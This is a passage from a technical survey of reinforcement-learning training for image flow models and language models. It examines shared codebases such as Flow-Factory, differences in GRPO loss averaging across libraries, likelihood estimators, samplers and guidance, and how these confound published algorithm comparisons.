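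Running every method through the same code makes it less likely that a bug weakens only the baseline. But a bug in a shared layer can still spread, as this one did.

### How Flow-Factory separates the parts

Ping and colleagues released Flow-Factory in February 2026. It divides the code into four types of component, and a configuration file specifies which to use.

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
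| Model adapter | Encodes prompts, runs the network, saves checkpoints |
| Trainer | Samples outputs, computes advantages, updates the weights |
| Reward model | Scores outputs, singly or as a group |
| Scheduler | Takes noisy sampling steps and computes their log-probabilities |

A developer who adds a model writes one adapter, and every existing trainer can then use it. M models and N algorithms therefore need M + N components instead of M × N programs. Ping and colleagues have kept adding to the repository. By late May 2026 it listed 7 trainers and 13 types of model, which meant 20 components instead of 91 programs. The new trainers include ones for DPO and two more recent methods, DGPO and CRD, and the models range from SD3.5-M to LTX-2, which generates video with sound.

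The M + N argument applies only to writing code. All 91 combinations still need testing, because an adapter and a trainer that each work with other partners may fail together. The maintainers say they have verified the configurations in the examples folder, meaning that training produced measurable gains. For any other combination, they advise starting from the closest example. The repository had no numbered releases, so anyone reporting results from it should give the exact commit.

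Some code remains specific to each algorithm. In Flow-Factory, each algorithm has its own trainer, which handles sampling and calculates advantages, so two algorithms could still normalise rewards differently. VeRL-Omni, a newer library for image and multimodal models, has a similar division. According to its *Trainer Interface*, one trainer handles Flow-GRPO and its relatives, while another handles DPO, DiffusionNFT and AWM. Comparing Flow-GRPO with DiffusionNFT in VeRL-Omni therefore means comparing two trainers, although both inherit the same data loading and validation code.

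### Noise schedules and cached prompts

The scheduler is a good example of a detail that separate repositories hide. Flow-GRPO's noisy sampler updates the image with

$$x_{t+dt} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\sqrt{|dt|}\,\epsilon$$

where $dt$ is negative, because sampling runs from $t=1$ down to $t=0$, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much fresh noise each step adds. Published methods choose $\sigma_t$ differently, and Flow-Factory makes the choice a single setting.

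| Setting | Noise $\sigma_t$ | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-SDE | $\eta\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ | Flow-GRPO |
| Dance-SDE | $\eta$ | DanceGRPO |
| CPS | $\sigma_{t-1}\sin(\eta\pi/2)$ | FlowCPS |
| ODE | 0 | DiffusionNFT and AWM |

All three noisy versions have a parameter $\eta$, but it means something different in each. With the same $\eta$, Flow-SDE's $\sigma_t$ is three times Dance-SDE's at $t=0.9$ and a third of it at $t=0.1$. Someone who copies $\eta$ from a DanceGRPO configuration into Flow-GRPO's code gets different exploration without any warning. The Flow-SDE formula also divides by zero at $t=1$, where sampling starts, so every implementation needs a special rule for that step.

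Flow-Factory also saves memory and time by caching encoded prompts. An image model contains a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers. The encoder's weights usually stay fixed during reinforcement learning, yet many training programs rerun it every time a prompt appears. Flow-Factory encodes every prompt once, stores the results on disk and removes the encoder from the GPU. Ping and colleagues measured the effect over 100 training steps of the image model FLUX.1-dev on eight H200 GPUs.

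| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Peak memory per GPU | 61.08 GB | 53.14 GB |
| Time per step | 144.02 s | 82.68 s |

Caching cut memory by 13% and made training 1.74 times as fast. The 100 steps would take about 32 GPU-hours without it and 18 with it. If one algorithm's repository cached prompts and another's did not, a comparison in GPU-hours would favor the first algorithm for a reason unrelated to its loss.

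### What the FLUX.1-dev test shows

Ping and colleagues reproduced Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and AWM on FLUX.1-dev with PickScore as the reward, switching between the algorithms in the configuration file. The reward curves matched those of the reference implementations in a similar number of steps, which is reasonable evidence that the three reimplementations learn at about the right speed.

The test doesn't rank the algorithms. Ping and colleagues give no table of final scores and mention no repeated runs. For the trained models, they report only sample images and the reward used in training. Errors that have little effect on PickScore could therefore go unnoticed. For example, a port that accidentally omitted Flow-GRPO's KL penalty could have produced nearly the same curve, since removing the penalty barely changed PickScore in the original experiments.

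### A shared codebase for robot control

*FLOWRL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using its shared code to run a comparison. It covers diffusion and flow models that control the movements of simulated robots. (It is unrelated to the language-model algorithm FlowRL, which is a baseline in *Beyond Normalization*.) The library's four layers are network architectures, generative models, algorithms, and a workflow layer that runs the experiments. The models are small compared with image-generation models, and most results are averages over ten training seeds.

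No algorithm did best on every task. On a set of walking and running tasks, two methods that weight the diffusion loss by estimated value did best overall, but SAC, an older algorithm without a diffusion model, was competitive on most tasks. On a second set, ordinary PPO beat all three diffusion methods.

For the online walking and running tasks, Gao and colleagues gave every method the same networks, hyperparameters and diffusion code, unless a method's paper had presented one of these as its main contribution. For offline training, they kept each method's original settings and copied some scores from the original papers. So although both sets of results come from the same library, the online results are closer to a comparison of losses, and the offline results are closer to a comparison of whole training recipes.

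Their additional experiments show how much the shared settings matter. Replacing a plain network with the more modern SimBa greatly improved every algorithm they tested on the hardest tasks. In separate repositories, if a new algorithm happened to use SimBa, readers could have credited the algorithm with that improvement. But sharing a setting can also bias the comparison. Any common number of denoising steps will suit some algorithms better than others, because QSM and SDAC improved steadily as the number rose from 2 to 50, while DACER got worse beyond five.

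Gao and colleagues also timed the algorithm QVPO in its original code and in their own library. Their version trained twice as fast, at 150.6 updates per second against 75.3. SDAC ran at 256.3 in their library, which is 3.4 times as fast as the original QVPO code but 1.7 times as fast as QVPO in the same library.

### One name, several losses

For language models, libraries such as TRL, verl and OpenRLHF already implement many algorithms side by side. In OpenRLHF, every algorithm goes through the same loss code and the user switches between them with one flag. This makes comparisons within a library fairly well controlled. Comparing results across libraries is harder, because "GRPO" doesn't refer to the same algorithm in all of them.

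One difference is how they average the loss. Write $\ell_{i,t}$ for the clipped objective at token $t$ of answer $i$, $T_i$ for the length of that answer and $G$ for the number of answers in the group. The original GRPO averages within each answer and then across answers:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t}$$

DAPO averages over all tokens at once:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t}$$

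Dr. GRPO divides by a constant $L$, usually the maximum answer length:

$$\frac{1}{LG}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t}$$

Anyone who runs "GRPO" with default settings will probably get the second formula. The table compares the original algorithm with the defaults documented for TRL in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* and for verl in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*.

| | Original GRPO | TRL default | verl default |
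|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | per answer | per token | per token |
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | yes | yes | yes |
| KL penalty | yes | no | no, but users should turn it on for GRPO |
| Answers per prompt | a group | 8 | 1, which users must raise |

A user who forgets to raise the number in the last row would be training with REINFORCE without a baseline instead of GRPO. GRPO needs a group of responses to compare, but verl's function for computing GRPO advantages accepts a group of one without reporting an error. It sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the advantage is simply the reward.

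The division by the standard deviation also matters. It raises the weight of a prompt with one right answer in eight, relative to a prompt with four, by a factor of about 1.5. Dr. GRPO removes this division and changes the averaging, but libraries don't always combine the two changes. In TRL, the Dr. GRPO loss setting changes only the averaging. *ENIGMA* (2025) used that setting, kept the division by the standard deviation, and applied clipping to whole answers instead of tokens. OpenRLHF describes its Dr. GRPO option only as removing the division.

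The library AReaL uses another version of GRPO, whose settings normalise advantages over the whole batch. Suppose a batch has two prompts, and the model gets every attempt at one right and every attempt at the other wrong. Normalising within groups gives every answer an advantage of zero, whereas normalising over the batch alone gives +1 to the correct answers and −1 to the incorrect ones. The model therefore learns from prompts that give no learning signal in ordinary GRPO.

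A setting named after a recipe may also implement only part of it. One of DAPO's five components is dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose answers all earn the same reward. As of November 2025, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* listed dynamic sampling as unsupported, so a TRL run with the loss set to "dapo" didn't use the full DAPO recipe.

### A worked example of the two averages

Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt, a right one with 100 tokens and a wrong one with 300. The rewards are 1 and 0, so the advantages are +1 and −1. At the first update, before the policy has changed, each token's gradient is the product of its advantage, the gradient of its log-probability, and a weight that depends on the averaging method.

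A parameter might affect only the word "therefore" and have a gradient of 1 wherever the word appears. In this example, the right answer uses "therefore" 10 times and the wrong one uses it 15 times.

| Averaging | Each token in the right answer | Each token in the wrong answer | Total for "therefore" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer | +1/200 | −1/600 | +0.025 |
| Per token | +1/400 | −1/400 | −0.0125 |
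| Constant, $L = 1{,}000$ | +1/2,000 | −1/2,000 | −0.0025 |

Given the same outputs and rewards, per-answer averaging makes the model more likely to write "therefore", because the word makes up a larger share of the right answer than of the wrong one, but per-token averaging makes it less likely to, because the word appears more times in the wrong answer.

Per-token and constant averaging give gradients here that point in the same direction but differ in size by a factor of five. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel out a fixed factor. But the per-token divisor changes with the length of the answers in each batch, so the two methods can still diverge over a training run.

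"Per token" is ambiguous when training uses several GPUs. *Loss Types*, a page in the documentation of the Swift library, distinguishes a per-token average taken over all GPUs from a variant that does not use the global count. If each answer in the example is on its own GPU, and each GPU averages over its own tokens before the software averages the two results, the weights become 1/200 and 1/600, the same as in the per-answer formula. Moving both answers to one GPU would then change the loss. verl avoids this by using the token count of the whole batch, and it raises an error if a multi-GPU run doesn't supply that count.

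Researchers disagree about which average is better. *Part I* (2025), a study of common tricks in training language models to reason, describes the argument that per-answer averaging makes each token in a long answer count for less, so the model learns little from long correct answers and is penalized too lightly for long wrong ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends per-answer averaging because under per-token averaging long answers dominate the loss and can push the model to write longer ones. Both descriptions fit the example, where per-token averaging raises the wrong answer's share of the total weight from 50% to 75%. Whether that helps probably depends on whether long answers in a given task tend to be right or wrong.

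### Accepting a port

Before using a port in a comparison, researchers should check it against the original code. The following order puts the cheap checks first.

1. Compare log-probabilities. Load the same weights into both codebases and give them the same finished outputs. For a language model, compare token by token, which reveals mistakes about whether the prompt or the end-of-text marker counts. For an image model with a noisy sampler, save every intermediate image and compare step by step. DiffusionNFT doesn't use log-probabilities, so compare the network's predictions instead. Use the same engine and precision on both sides, since Hugging Face notes that software built for fast generation can give slightly different probabilities from software built for training.

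2. Compare losses and gradients on a frozen batch. The batch should include answers of different lengths, a group with identical rewards, and some outputs from an older checkpoint. For image losses that draw random noise, save the noise too. Then split the batch into smaller pieces and spread it over more GPUs. The gradient should stay the same apart from rounding, and a change would expose bugs like those in DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF.

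3. Reproduce a published curve with the original model, reward and settings, before changing any of them. It is better to run the original code as well, because the published curve may depend on settings that the paper doesn't list. With a few seeds for each, the port's curves should fall within the range of the original's.

4. Ask the original authors to check the configuration, ideally before anyone knows who won. They may know about settings missing from the paper, such as Flow-GRPO's guidance scale.

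Step 2 includes older outputs to test clipping. Immediately after sampling, every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so two implementations with different clipping rules would match. For example, verl's standard loss has an extra rule that is off by default in TRL. Suppose a token has an advantage of −1 and has become five times as probable since the model produced it. The usual PPO formula gives a loss of 5 and pushes the probability down. verl caps the loss at 3, so the gradient is zero and the token doesn't affect the update.

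The first two checks require no training run and are more specific than a reward curve. Per-answer and per-token averaging may both produce rising reward curves, but a comparison on a frozen batch immediately shows that they don't match.

### Signs of a faulty port

Some symptoms point to a particular cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Probability ratios differ from 1 before the first update | Dropout left on, or different engines for sampling and training |
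| Gradients point the same way but differ in size | A different constant divisor or standard-deviation formula |
| Gradients point in different directions | Different averaging, clipping or choice of tokens |
| Gradients change with the number of GPUs | Averaging on each GPU separately |
| Answers get longer while accuracy stays flat | Possibly per-token averaging, according to *What Broke &amp; Why* |

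A faithful port of an algorithm can still collapse during training, because the problem may be in the published formula. Gao and colleagues traced occasional collapses of FPO++, one of the diffusion versions of PPO, to its published loss, which has no lower limit for actions with negative advantages. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss indefinitely.

The most damaging faults are probably those that only make an algorithm learn somewhat less well, because the run still finishes, the curve still rises, and the algorithm ends up just a few points behind. Researchers have much more incentive to investigate when their own method performs badly than when a baseline does, which may be how the bugs in DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF survived through several papers. One safeguard is to compare every baseline with its best published score on the same model and explain any shortfall before ranking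 it. AWM's low GenEval score in the comparison by Choi and colleagues would need such an explanation.

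## Separating the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler in image models

Turning guidance off may explain part of AWM's low score. Choi and colleagues did this to match their own setup but kept AWM's published hyperparameters, which were chosen with guidance on and may not suit training without it. They also trained AWM for fewer epochs (rounds of generating images and updating the model) than the methods that scored higher. A correct port of AWM could therefore still have scored 0.89.

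### An algorithm's name covers many choices

The name of an image algorithm usually refers to its loss, but each paper's method also fixes a way to estimate likelihood, a sampler, a guidance setting and a training schedule. Choi and colleagues, who developed PEPG, list these settings for GenEval.

| | Flow-GRPO | AWM | DiffusionNFT | PEPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood estimated from | the denoising path | the finished image | not needed | the finished image |
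| Sampler for rollouts | SDE, 10 steps | ODE, 14 steps | ODE, 10 steps | ODE, 10 steps |
| Guidance scale in training | 4.5 | off | off | off |
| Prompts per epoch | 48 | 72 | 48 | 48 |
| Updates per epoch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Epochs | 4,100 | 200 | 500 | 360 |

No two columns differ in only one row, so a difference in score between any two of these methods has several possible causes.

Some choices missing from the table can determine whether training works. DiffusionNFT generates its images with a slowly updated copy of the model. When Zheng and colleagues copied the new weights into it immediately, the model learned quickly at first and then became unstable, but when the copy kept 90% of its old weights at each update, learning was slow. Training also collapsed when they gave more weight to the loss on nearly clean images. Someone who reimplemented only the DiffusionNFT loss could easily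 get the update rate or the weighting wrong and conclude that the loss was bad.

### Estimating likelihood from the denoising path

PPO and GRPO need the ratio between an output's probability now and its probability when the model produced it. With an SDE sampler, each denoising step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution. Flow-GRPO's update formula, without its final noise term, gives the mean $\mu_\theta$, and the variance is $s_t^2 = \sigma_t^2\,|dt|$. The log-probability of the point that the sampler actually reached is then

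$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+dt} \mid x_t) = -\frac{\|x_{t+dt} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2 s_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

and adding this up over all the steps gives the log-probability of the whole path. The training code saves every intermediate image. Later it runs the updated network on each saved $x_t$, finds the new mean, and compares:

$$\log \rho_t = \frac{\|x_{t+dt} - \mu_{\mathrm{old}}\|^2 - \|x_{t+dt} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2 s_t^2}$$

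This can't work with an ODE sampler, because $s_t = 0$ and the formula divides by zero. The old network determines exactly one next point and the updated network determines a slightly different one, so the updated policy would never produce the saved path.

The sum is the log-probability of one path, and many paths can end in the same image. A policy gradient can still use it, because averaging the advantage times the gradient of the path's log-probability gives the correct gradient of the noisy sampler's expected reward. However, the estimate has very high variance.

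Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, worked out how noisy it is. Let $d$ be the distance that training has moved a step's mean, measured in standard deviations of that step's noise. For a random standard normal number $z$, the log-ratio is

$$\log \rho_t = d\,z - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

If $d = 0.1$, the systematic part is −0.005 and the random part has a standard deviation of 0.1, 20 times as large. Clipping acts on this noisy number, so it can block an update that hardly moved the policy and let through one that moved it much further. Flow-DPPO replaces clipping with a limit on $d^2/2$, the exact KL divergence between the old and new versions of the step. It reports higher rewards, and stable training when the model makes several passes over the same images, where clipping did worse.

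Flow-GRPO also avoids using the ratio for the whole path, by clipping each step's ratio separately and averaging the results. If each of 10 steps has become 5% more probable, the ratio for the whole path is about 1.63, but the average of the step ratios is 1.05.

With this estimator, changing the sampler also changes the loss. Zheng and colleagues showed that Flow-GRPO's first update moves the network's prediction in the direction of the added noise, scaled by the advantage and by a weight that depends on the sampler. For Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and equal step sizes, the weight is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$, so a step at $t = 0.1$ counts nine times as much as a step at $t = 0.9$. With DanceGRPO's constant noise level of 0.7, the ratio is about three. Switching the noise schedule in a library like Flow-Factory therefore changes both how the model explores and how much it learns from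 each step.

### Estimating likelihood from the finished image

The other estimator needs only the finished image $x_0$. It gives a lower bound on the image's log-probability, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

1. Add noise to the finished image, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$. Since the code chose $\epsilon$, it knows the true direction $v = \epsilon - x_0$.

2. Consider an SDE sampler with $\sigma_t^2 = 2t/(1-t)$, the noise level of the standard reverse process. Putting this into the formula for the mean gives a step of $\big[2v_\theta + x_t/(1-t)\big]dt$ for the model. A step that was certain to lead back to $x_0$ would have the same form and the same variance, with the true $v$ in place of $v_\theta$.

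3. The two means differ by $2(v_\theta - v)\,dt$. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance:

$$\frac{4\|v_\theta - v\|^2\,dt^2}{2 \cdot \frac{2t}{1-t}\,|dt|} = \frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta - v\|^2\,|dt|$$

4. The log-probability of the image is at least a constant minus the sum of these divergences over all the steps. With fine steps, this gives

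$$\log \pi_\theta(x_0) \;\ge\; C - \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t) - (\epsilon - x_0)\|^2\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the ordinary training loss for flow matching, apart from the weight $(1-t)/t$. The bound on an image's probability is higher when the model is better at removing noise from that image.

The formula doesn't include the denoising path, so the image can come from any sampler, including ODE and SDE samplers, and the code doesn't have to save intermediate images. But the bound isn't necessarily accurate for every sampler. A 10-step ODE sampler, for example, produces a somewhat different distribution of images from the finely stepped process in the derivation, and the estimate doesn't account for this difference.

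In practice, Choi and colleagues simplify further by drawing a single $t$ and $\epsilon$ for each estimate and using the same draw for the old and new networks. If the weighted error on an image falls from 0.50 with the old network to 0.45 with the new one, the estimated probability ratio is $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. They also tested three weights, each with one noise level per estimate and with all noise levels: the $(1-t)/t$ from the derivation, a constant weight of 1, and an adaptive weight that divides by the size of the current error. In both cases, training worked well with the constant and adaptive weights but not with the derived weight.

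This fits poorly with the idea that better likelihood estimates produce better training, since the derived weight is the one that gives a true bound. DiffusionNFT also performs well without estimating likelihood at all. Both DiffusionNFT and PEPG add noise to finished images and train on a squared error, which may matter more than the quality of the likelihood estimate.

### The comparison by Choi and colleagues

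Choi and colleagues set out to vary the loss, the estimator and the sampler separately on SD3.5-M. They used four losses.

- EPG is close to REINFORCE. It subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't clip or divide by the standard deviation.
- PEPG adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the images.
- PAR fits the change in log-probability to the advantage by least squares.
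- GRPO keeps its usual clipping and division by the standard deviation.

All the runs used LoRA adapters of the same size, 24 images per prompt, and GenEval as the reward. PickScore was not part of the reward. "Path" and "image" in the table are the two estimators.

| Loss | Estimator | Sampler | Updates per epoch | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | path | SDE | not listed | 0.92 | 21.39 |
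| EPG | path | SDE with guidance | not listed | 0.95 | 22.48 |
| EPG | image | SDE | 1 | 0.90 | 22.00 |
| EPG | image | ODE | 2 | 0.96 | 22.77 |
| PEPG | image | SDE | 2 | 0.96 | 23.25 |
| PEPG | image | ODE | 2 | 0.96 | 22.85 |
| PAR | image | SDE | 1 | 0.94 | 22.79 |
| PAR | image | ODE | 2 | 0.96 | 22.97 |
| GRPO | image | ODE | not listed | 0.94 | 22.45 |

They conclude that the estimator matters most and the loss has little effect. The ODE rows support the claim about the loss, since all four losses scored between 0.94 and 0.96. GRPO's clipping gave no visible benefit in those rows.

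The final scores don't support the first half. Only one pair of rows changes the estimator alone, and both rows use EPG with an SDE sampler and no guidance. The path estimator scored 0.92 on GenEval and the image estimator 0.90, but the image estimator had the higher PickScore, 22.00 to 21.39. Changing the loss while keeping the image estimator and the SDE sampler raised GenEval from 0.90 to 0.96. Judged by final GenEval scores alone, the loss mattered more than the estimator in the SDE runs.

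The three new losses have the same theoretical optimum, but the runs ended too far from it for this to explain their similar scores. In the idealized version of PEPG, each round moves the policy a fraction $\eta/(1+\eta)$ of the remaining way to the optimum, measured in log-probability. The runs used $\eta = 0.0001$, so 360 epochs at one round per epoch would cover about 3.5% of the distance. The losses must therefore behave similarly early in training, which is an empirical result and could change with longer runs or larger steps.

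### Where the speedup comes from

Choi and colleagues have a stronger argument based on training time. They measured the GPU-hours needed to reach 0.95 on GenEval.

| Method | Estimator | Sampler | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEPG | image | ODE | 90.0 ± 4.5 |
| PAR | image | ODE | 101.7 ± 9.6 |
| Flow-GRPO | path | SDE with guidance | 423 |
| EPG | path | SDE | 750.3 ± 69.2, with a listed score of 0.93 |

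The image estimator with an ODE sampler needs much less compute than the path estimator with an SDE sampler, and the gap is too large to be random variation between runs. This is a good reason to choose the first combination for training SD3.5-M on GenEval.

But most of the speedup over Flow-GRPO came with the change of sampler. Choi and colleagues also report that training using the image estimator with an SDE sampler was 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, at about 340 GPU-hours. Switching to the ODE sampler made training another 3.8 times as fast, or 4.68 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, mainly because the ODE sampler used 10 steps per image and the SDE sampler used 40.

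The estimator is still partly responsible for the second change, because the path estimator doesn't allow an ODE sampler. The 1.24 probably also understates the estimator's effect. Flow-GRPO took 10 steps with guidance, which is 20 runs of the network per image, while the SDE version of the new method needed 40. The SDE version was still faster because it reached the target after seeing far fewer prompts. But guidance and the loss also changed, so the saving in prompts isn't purely an effect of the estimator.

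Only one pair of runs isolates the estimator, and it doesn't show which estimator is faster because neither run reached 0.95. EPG with the image estimator and an SDE sampler finished at 0.90, and EPG with the path estimator is listed at 0.92 in one table and 0.93 in another. Comparing the times they took to reach a lower target, such as 0.85, would help.

PEPG's lead over DiffusionNFT is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the loss hardly matters. Both methods use finished images, a 10-step ODE sampler and no guidance, yet Choi and colleagues found PEPG twice as fast. The difference in loss may explain much of this gap, but other differences may explain it instead, such as PEPG making two updates per epoch while DiffusionNFT made one.

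### Missing combinations and unequal settings

Four losses, two estimators and two samplers give 16 combinations, but four are impossible because the path estimator can't use an ODE sampler. Choi and colleagues ran eight of the remaining twelve, plus a guided version of one. They never ran the path estimator with PEPG, PAR or GRPO, or GRPO with the image estimator and an SDE sampler.

The missing path runs matter because EPG may work poorly with the path estimator. EPG has no clipping, and path ratios are noisy. Flow-GRPO, which uses the same estimator with clipping and guidance, reached 0.95 in a little over half the time that EPG ran without reaching it. Flow-DPPO's results also suggest that the way a loss limits each update matters a great deal when the ratios come from paths. If so, the size of the estimator's effect depends on the loss, and testing one loss isn't enough to measure it.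 Compute is the obvious reason these runs are missing. At 750 GPU-hours per run, three repeats of the three missing path combinations would take about 6,750 GPU-hours.

The combinations they did run had unequal settings. With the SDE sampler, PEPG made two updates per epoch and scored 0.96, while EPG and PAR made one and scored 0.90 and 0.94. The extra updates could explain PEPG's lead, but this is uncertain because another table in the same appendix lists one update per epoch for the SDE version of their method. EPG with the SDE sampler was also the only run that needed gradient clipping to stay stable. Clipping limits the size of each update, so it may have slowed that run down.

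The noise level is ambiguous too. The paper gives it as 0.7 for both Flow-GRPO and its own SDE runs, but its formula for the noise includes an extra factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so 0.7 in that formula equals 0.99 on Flow-GRPO's scale. The code would show which scale the paper's runs used. Either way, the noise is below the level at which the paper's derivation turns path probabilities into image probabilities.

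Choi and colleagues used the same KL strength and step-size parameter for all the GenEval runs whose settings they list, and they do not report tuning these separately for each combination. The comparison is therefore closer to a test of the losses under shared settings than of each loss at its best. A loss that needed a different learning rate would look worse than it is.

They repeated three of the nine runs with three seeds each. On GenEval, PEPG with the image estimator and ODE sampler averaged 0.95 ± 0.01, and PAR averaged 0.96 ± 0.00. For the third, EPG with the path estimator, they give the spread in GPU-hours but not in score. Scores other than GenEval varied more. On HPSv2.1, another model of human preferences, PAR scored 0.300 in its single run in the main table but averaged 0.263 ± 0.009 over its three repeats, so small differences in the columns other than GenEval mean little.

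Finally, the ablation covers only one base model. Choi and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev and raised its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.93, but only with PEPG, the image estimator and the ODE sampler. This is evidence that their preferred combination works on a second model, but it doesn't test whether the estimator matters more than the loss there.

### How guidance changes the apparent gain

Guidance calculates the direction of each denoising step from two runs of the network:

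$$v_{\mathrm{guided}} = v_{\mathrm{no\ prompt}} + s\,(v_{\mathrm{prompt}} - v_{\mathrm{no\ prompt}})$$

At $s = 1$, this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. At $s = 4.5$, the scale that Choi and colleagues list for Flow-GRPO, it is 4.5 times as far from the prediction without a prompt.

The scores that Liu and colleagues give for the untrained SD3.5-M match the guided scores that Zheng and colleagues measured.

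| Untrained SD3.5-M | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO paper | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 |
| DiffusionNFT paper, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 |
| DiffusionNFT paper, without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 |

All three scores agree to the last digit, so Flow-GRPO almost certainly started from the guided model. Turning guidance on raises the GenEval score by 0.39 without any training, which is more than the 0.32 that Flow-GRPO then adds by training the guided model.

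The reported gain therefore depends heavily on which starting point a paper uses.

| Method | Guidance in training | Start | End | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, original | on | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Flow-GRPO, retrained for the DiffusionNFT paper | off | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| DiffusionNFT, one reward | off | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

From the same unguided start, the two methods gain almost the same amount. Most of Flow-GRPO's extra gain in the second row comes from learning to generate images without guidance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can replace guidance. This has the real benefit of halving the compute needed to generate each image, but that is different from making better images than the guided model could.

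Choi and colleagues report that their method raises GenEval from 0.24 to 0.95. The 0.24 is the base model's score without guidance, but according to their appendix, they scored all methods on GenEval with guidance at 4.5. The base model scores 0.63 with guidance, so the gain is 0.32 instead of 0.71 when both scores use it. This mismatch doesn't affect the ranking of their own runs, which they scored in the same way, but it does affect comparisons with other papers. For example, they report a guided score of 0.95 for DiffusionNFT, while the original paper reports 0.98 without guidance.

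Guidance can even vary within one table. In their appendix, Zheng and colleagues found that models trained only on text rendering did badly on other measures, so they turned guidance on when scoring those models on everything except text. They scored the models trained on GenEval or PickScore without guidance. On GenEval, the text-trained DiffusionNFT model scored 0.54 with guidance and the PickScore-trained one 0.53 without it, so their near tie is weak evidence of which kind of training generalizes better.

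Guidance also affects whether the likelihood estimate matches the sampler. When Flow-GRPO samples with guidance, it uses the guided prediction in the mean of each step, so the path probabilities correctly describe the guided sampler. Training then has to handle both runs of the network, which Zheng and colleagues consider complicated and inefficient. With the image estimator, guided rollouts would come from a different distribution than the one the loss uses to estimate probabilities. Choi and colleagues cite this mismatch as a reason to train without guidance.

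The safest approach is to score the base model and every trained model both with and without guidance. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* compares its method with Flow-GRPO both ways. It also notes that the OneIG-Bench reasoning score seems to favor guidance, so testing in only one setting could favor one model for reasons unrelated to training.

### Training with noise and testing without it

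Flow-GRPO trains with an SDE sampler, but users normally generate images with an ODE sampler. Liu and colleagues found that the training noise has to fall within a certain range. On text rendering, a noise level of 0.1 gave too little exploration and slow learning. Raising it to 0.7 sped learning up, but raising it further to 1.0 made no difference. Much more noise ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

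Flow-GRPO can train on lower-quality images because it relies only on which images in a group are better than the others. With 40 steps, the SDE and ODE samplers gave images that looked the same. With the 10 SDE steps that Flow-GRPO uses in training, colors drifted and fine details blurred, but the final reward wasn't lower.

Methods that train on the finished images depend more on the sampler, because they learn from the pixels as well as the rewards. Zheng and colleagues changed only the rollout sampler in DiffusionNFT and found that ODE samplers did better than SDE samplers, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. This is a cleaner test of the sampler than comparing DiffusionNFT with Flow-GRPO. But the result doesn't hold for every loss. In the runs by Choi and colleagues, PEPG scored the same on GenEval with either sampler and higher on PickScore with the SDE sampler,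 although the SDE sampler used four times as many steps.

Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, studied how much reward a model loses when it trains with noise and generates without it. For simple models with Gaussian data, they proved that the difference in reward shrinks towards zero as the noising process gets longer. They also give a more general bound on the difference, which grows in proportion to the noise level. This bound assumes that the denoising process pulls nearby images together strongly enough, which may not hold for a large image model.

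They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image model, on PickScore with DDPO, an earlier policy-gradient method that also uses path probabilities. They scored the same weights with both samplers throughout training.

| Training step | PickScore with SDE | PickScore with ODE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.82 | 20.73 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 22.07 | 21.88 | 0.19 |
| 1,400 | 22.42 | 22.32 | 0.10 |
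| 1,476, after collapse | 18.92 | 17.04 | 1.88 |

Before the collapse, nearly all of the improvement carried over to the ODE sampler. The model gained about 1.6 points with that sampler, and the difference between samplers was never more than about 0.2. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the difference shrinks as training improves the model. It fell from 0.16 to 0.02 on ImageReward, a preference model they didn't train on, but on PickScore itself it rose and then returned to roughly where it started.

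The direction of the difference can also change. When Sheng and colleagues trained FLUX.1 with MixGRPO, which adds noise during only some of the denoising steps, the ODE sampler scored higher than the mixed sampler used in training. So no fixed correction would convert SDE scores into ODE scores.

These differences are small compared with the effect of guidance, but they can change a close ranking. Sheng and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore at three noise levels for 200 steps each. On their scale, 1.0 is the noise of the standard reverse process, and Flow-GRPO's setting of 0.7 would be about 0.5.

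| Noise level in training | PickScore with SDE | PickScore with ODE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 21.28 | 21.11 |
| 1.2 | 21.33 | 21.17 |
| 1.5 | 21.36 | 21.10 |

The highest noise level ranks first with the SDE sampler and last with the ODE sampler. The gaps are only a few hundredths of a point, so another seed might change the order. Still, the right-hand column is the relevant one when choosing a noise level for a model that will generate images with an ODE sampler.

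## Tuning each algorithm fairly

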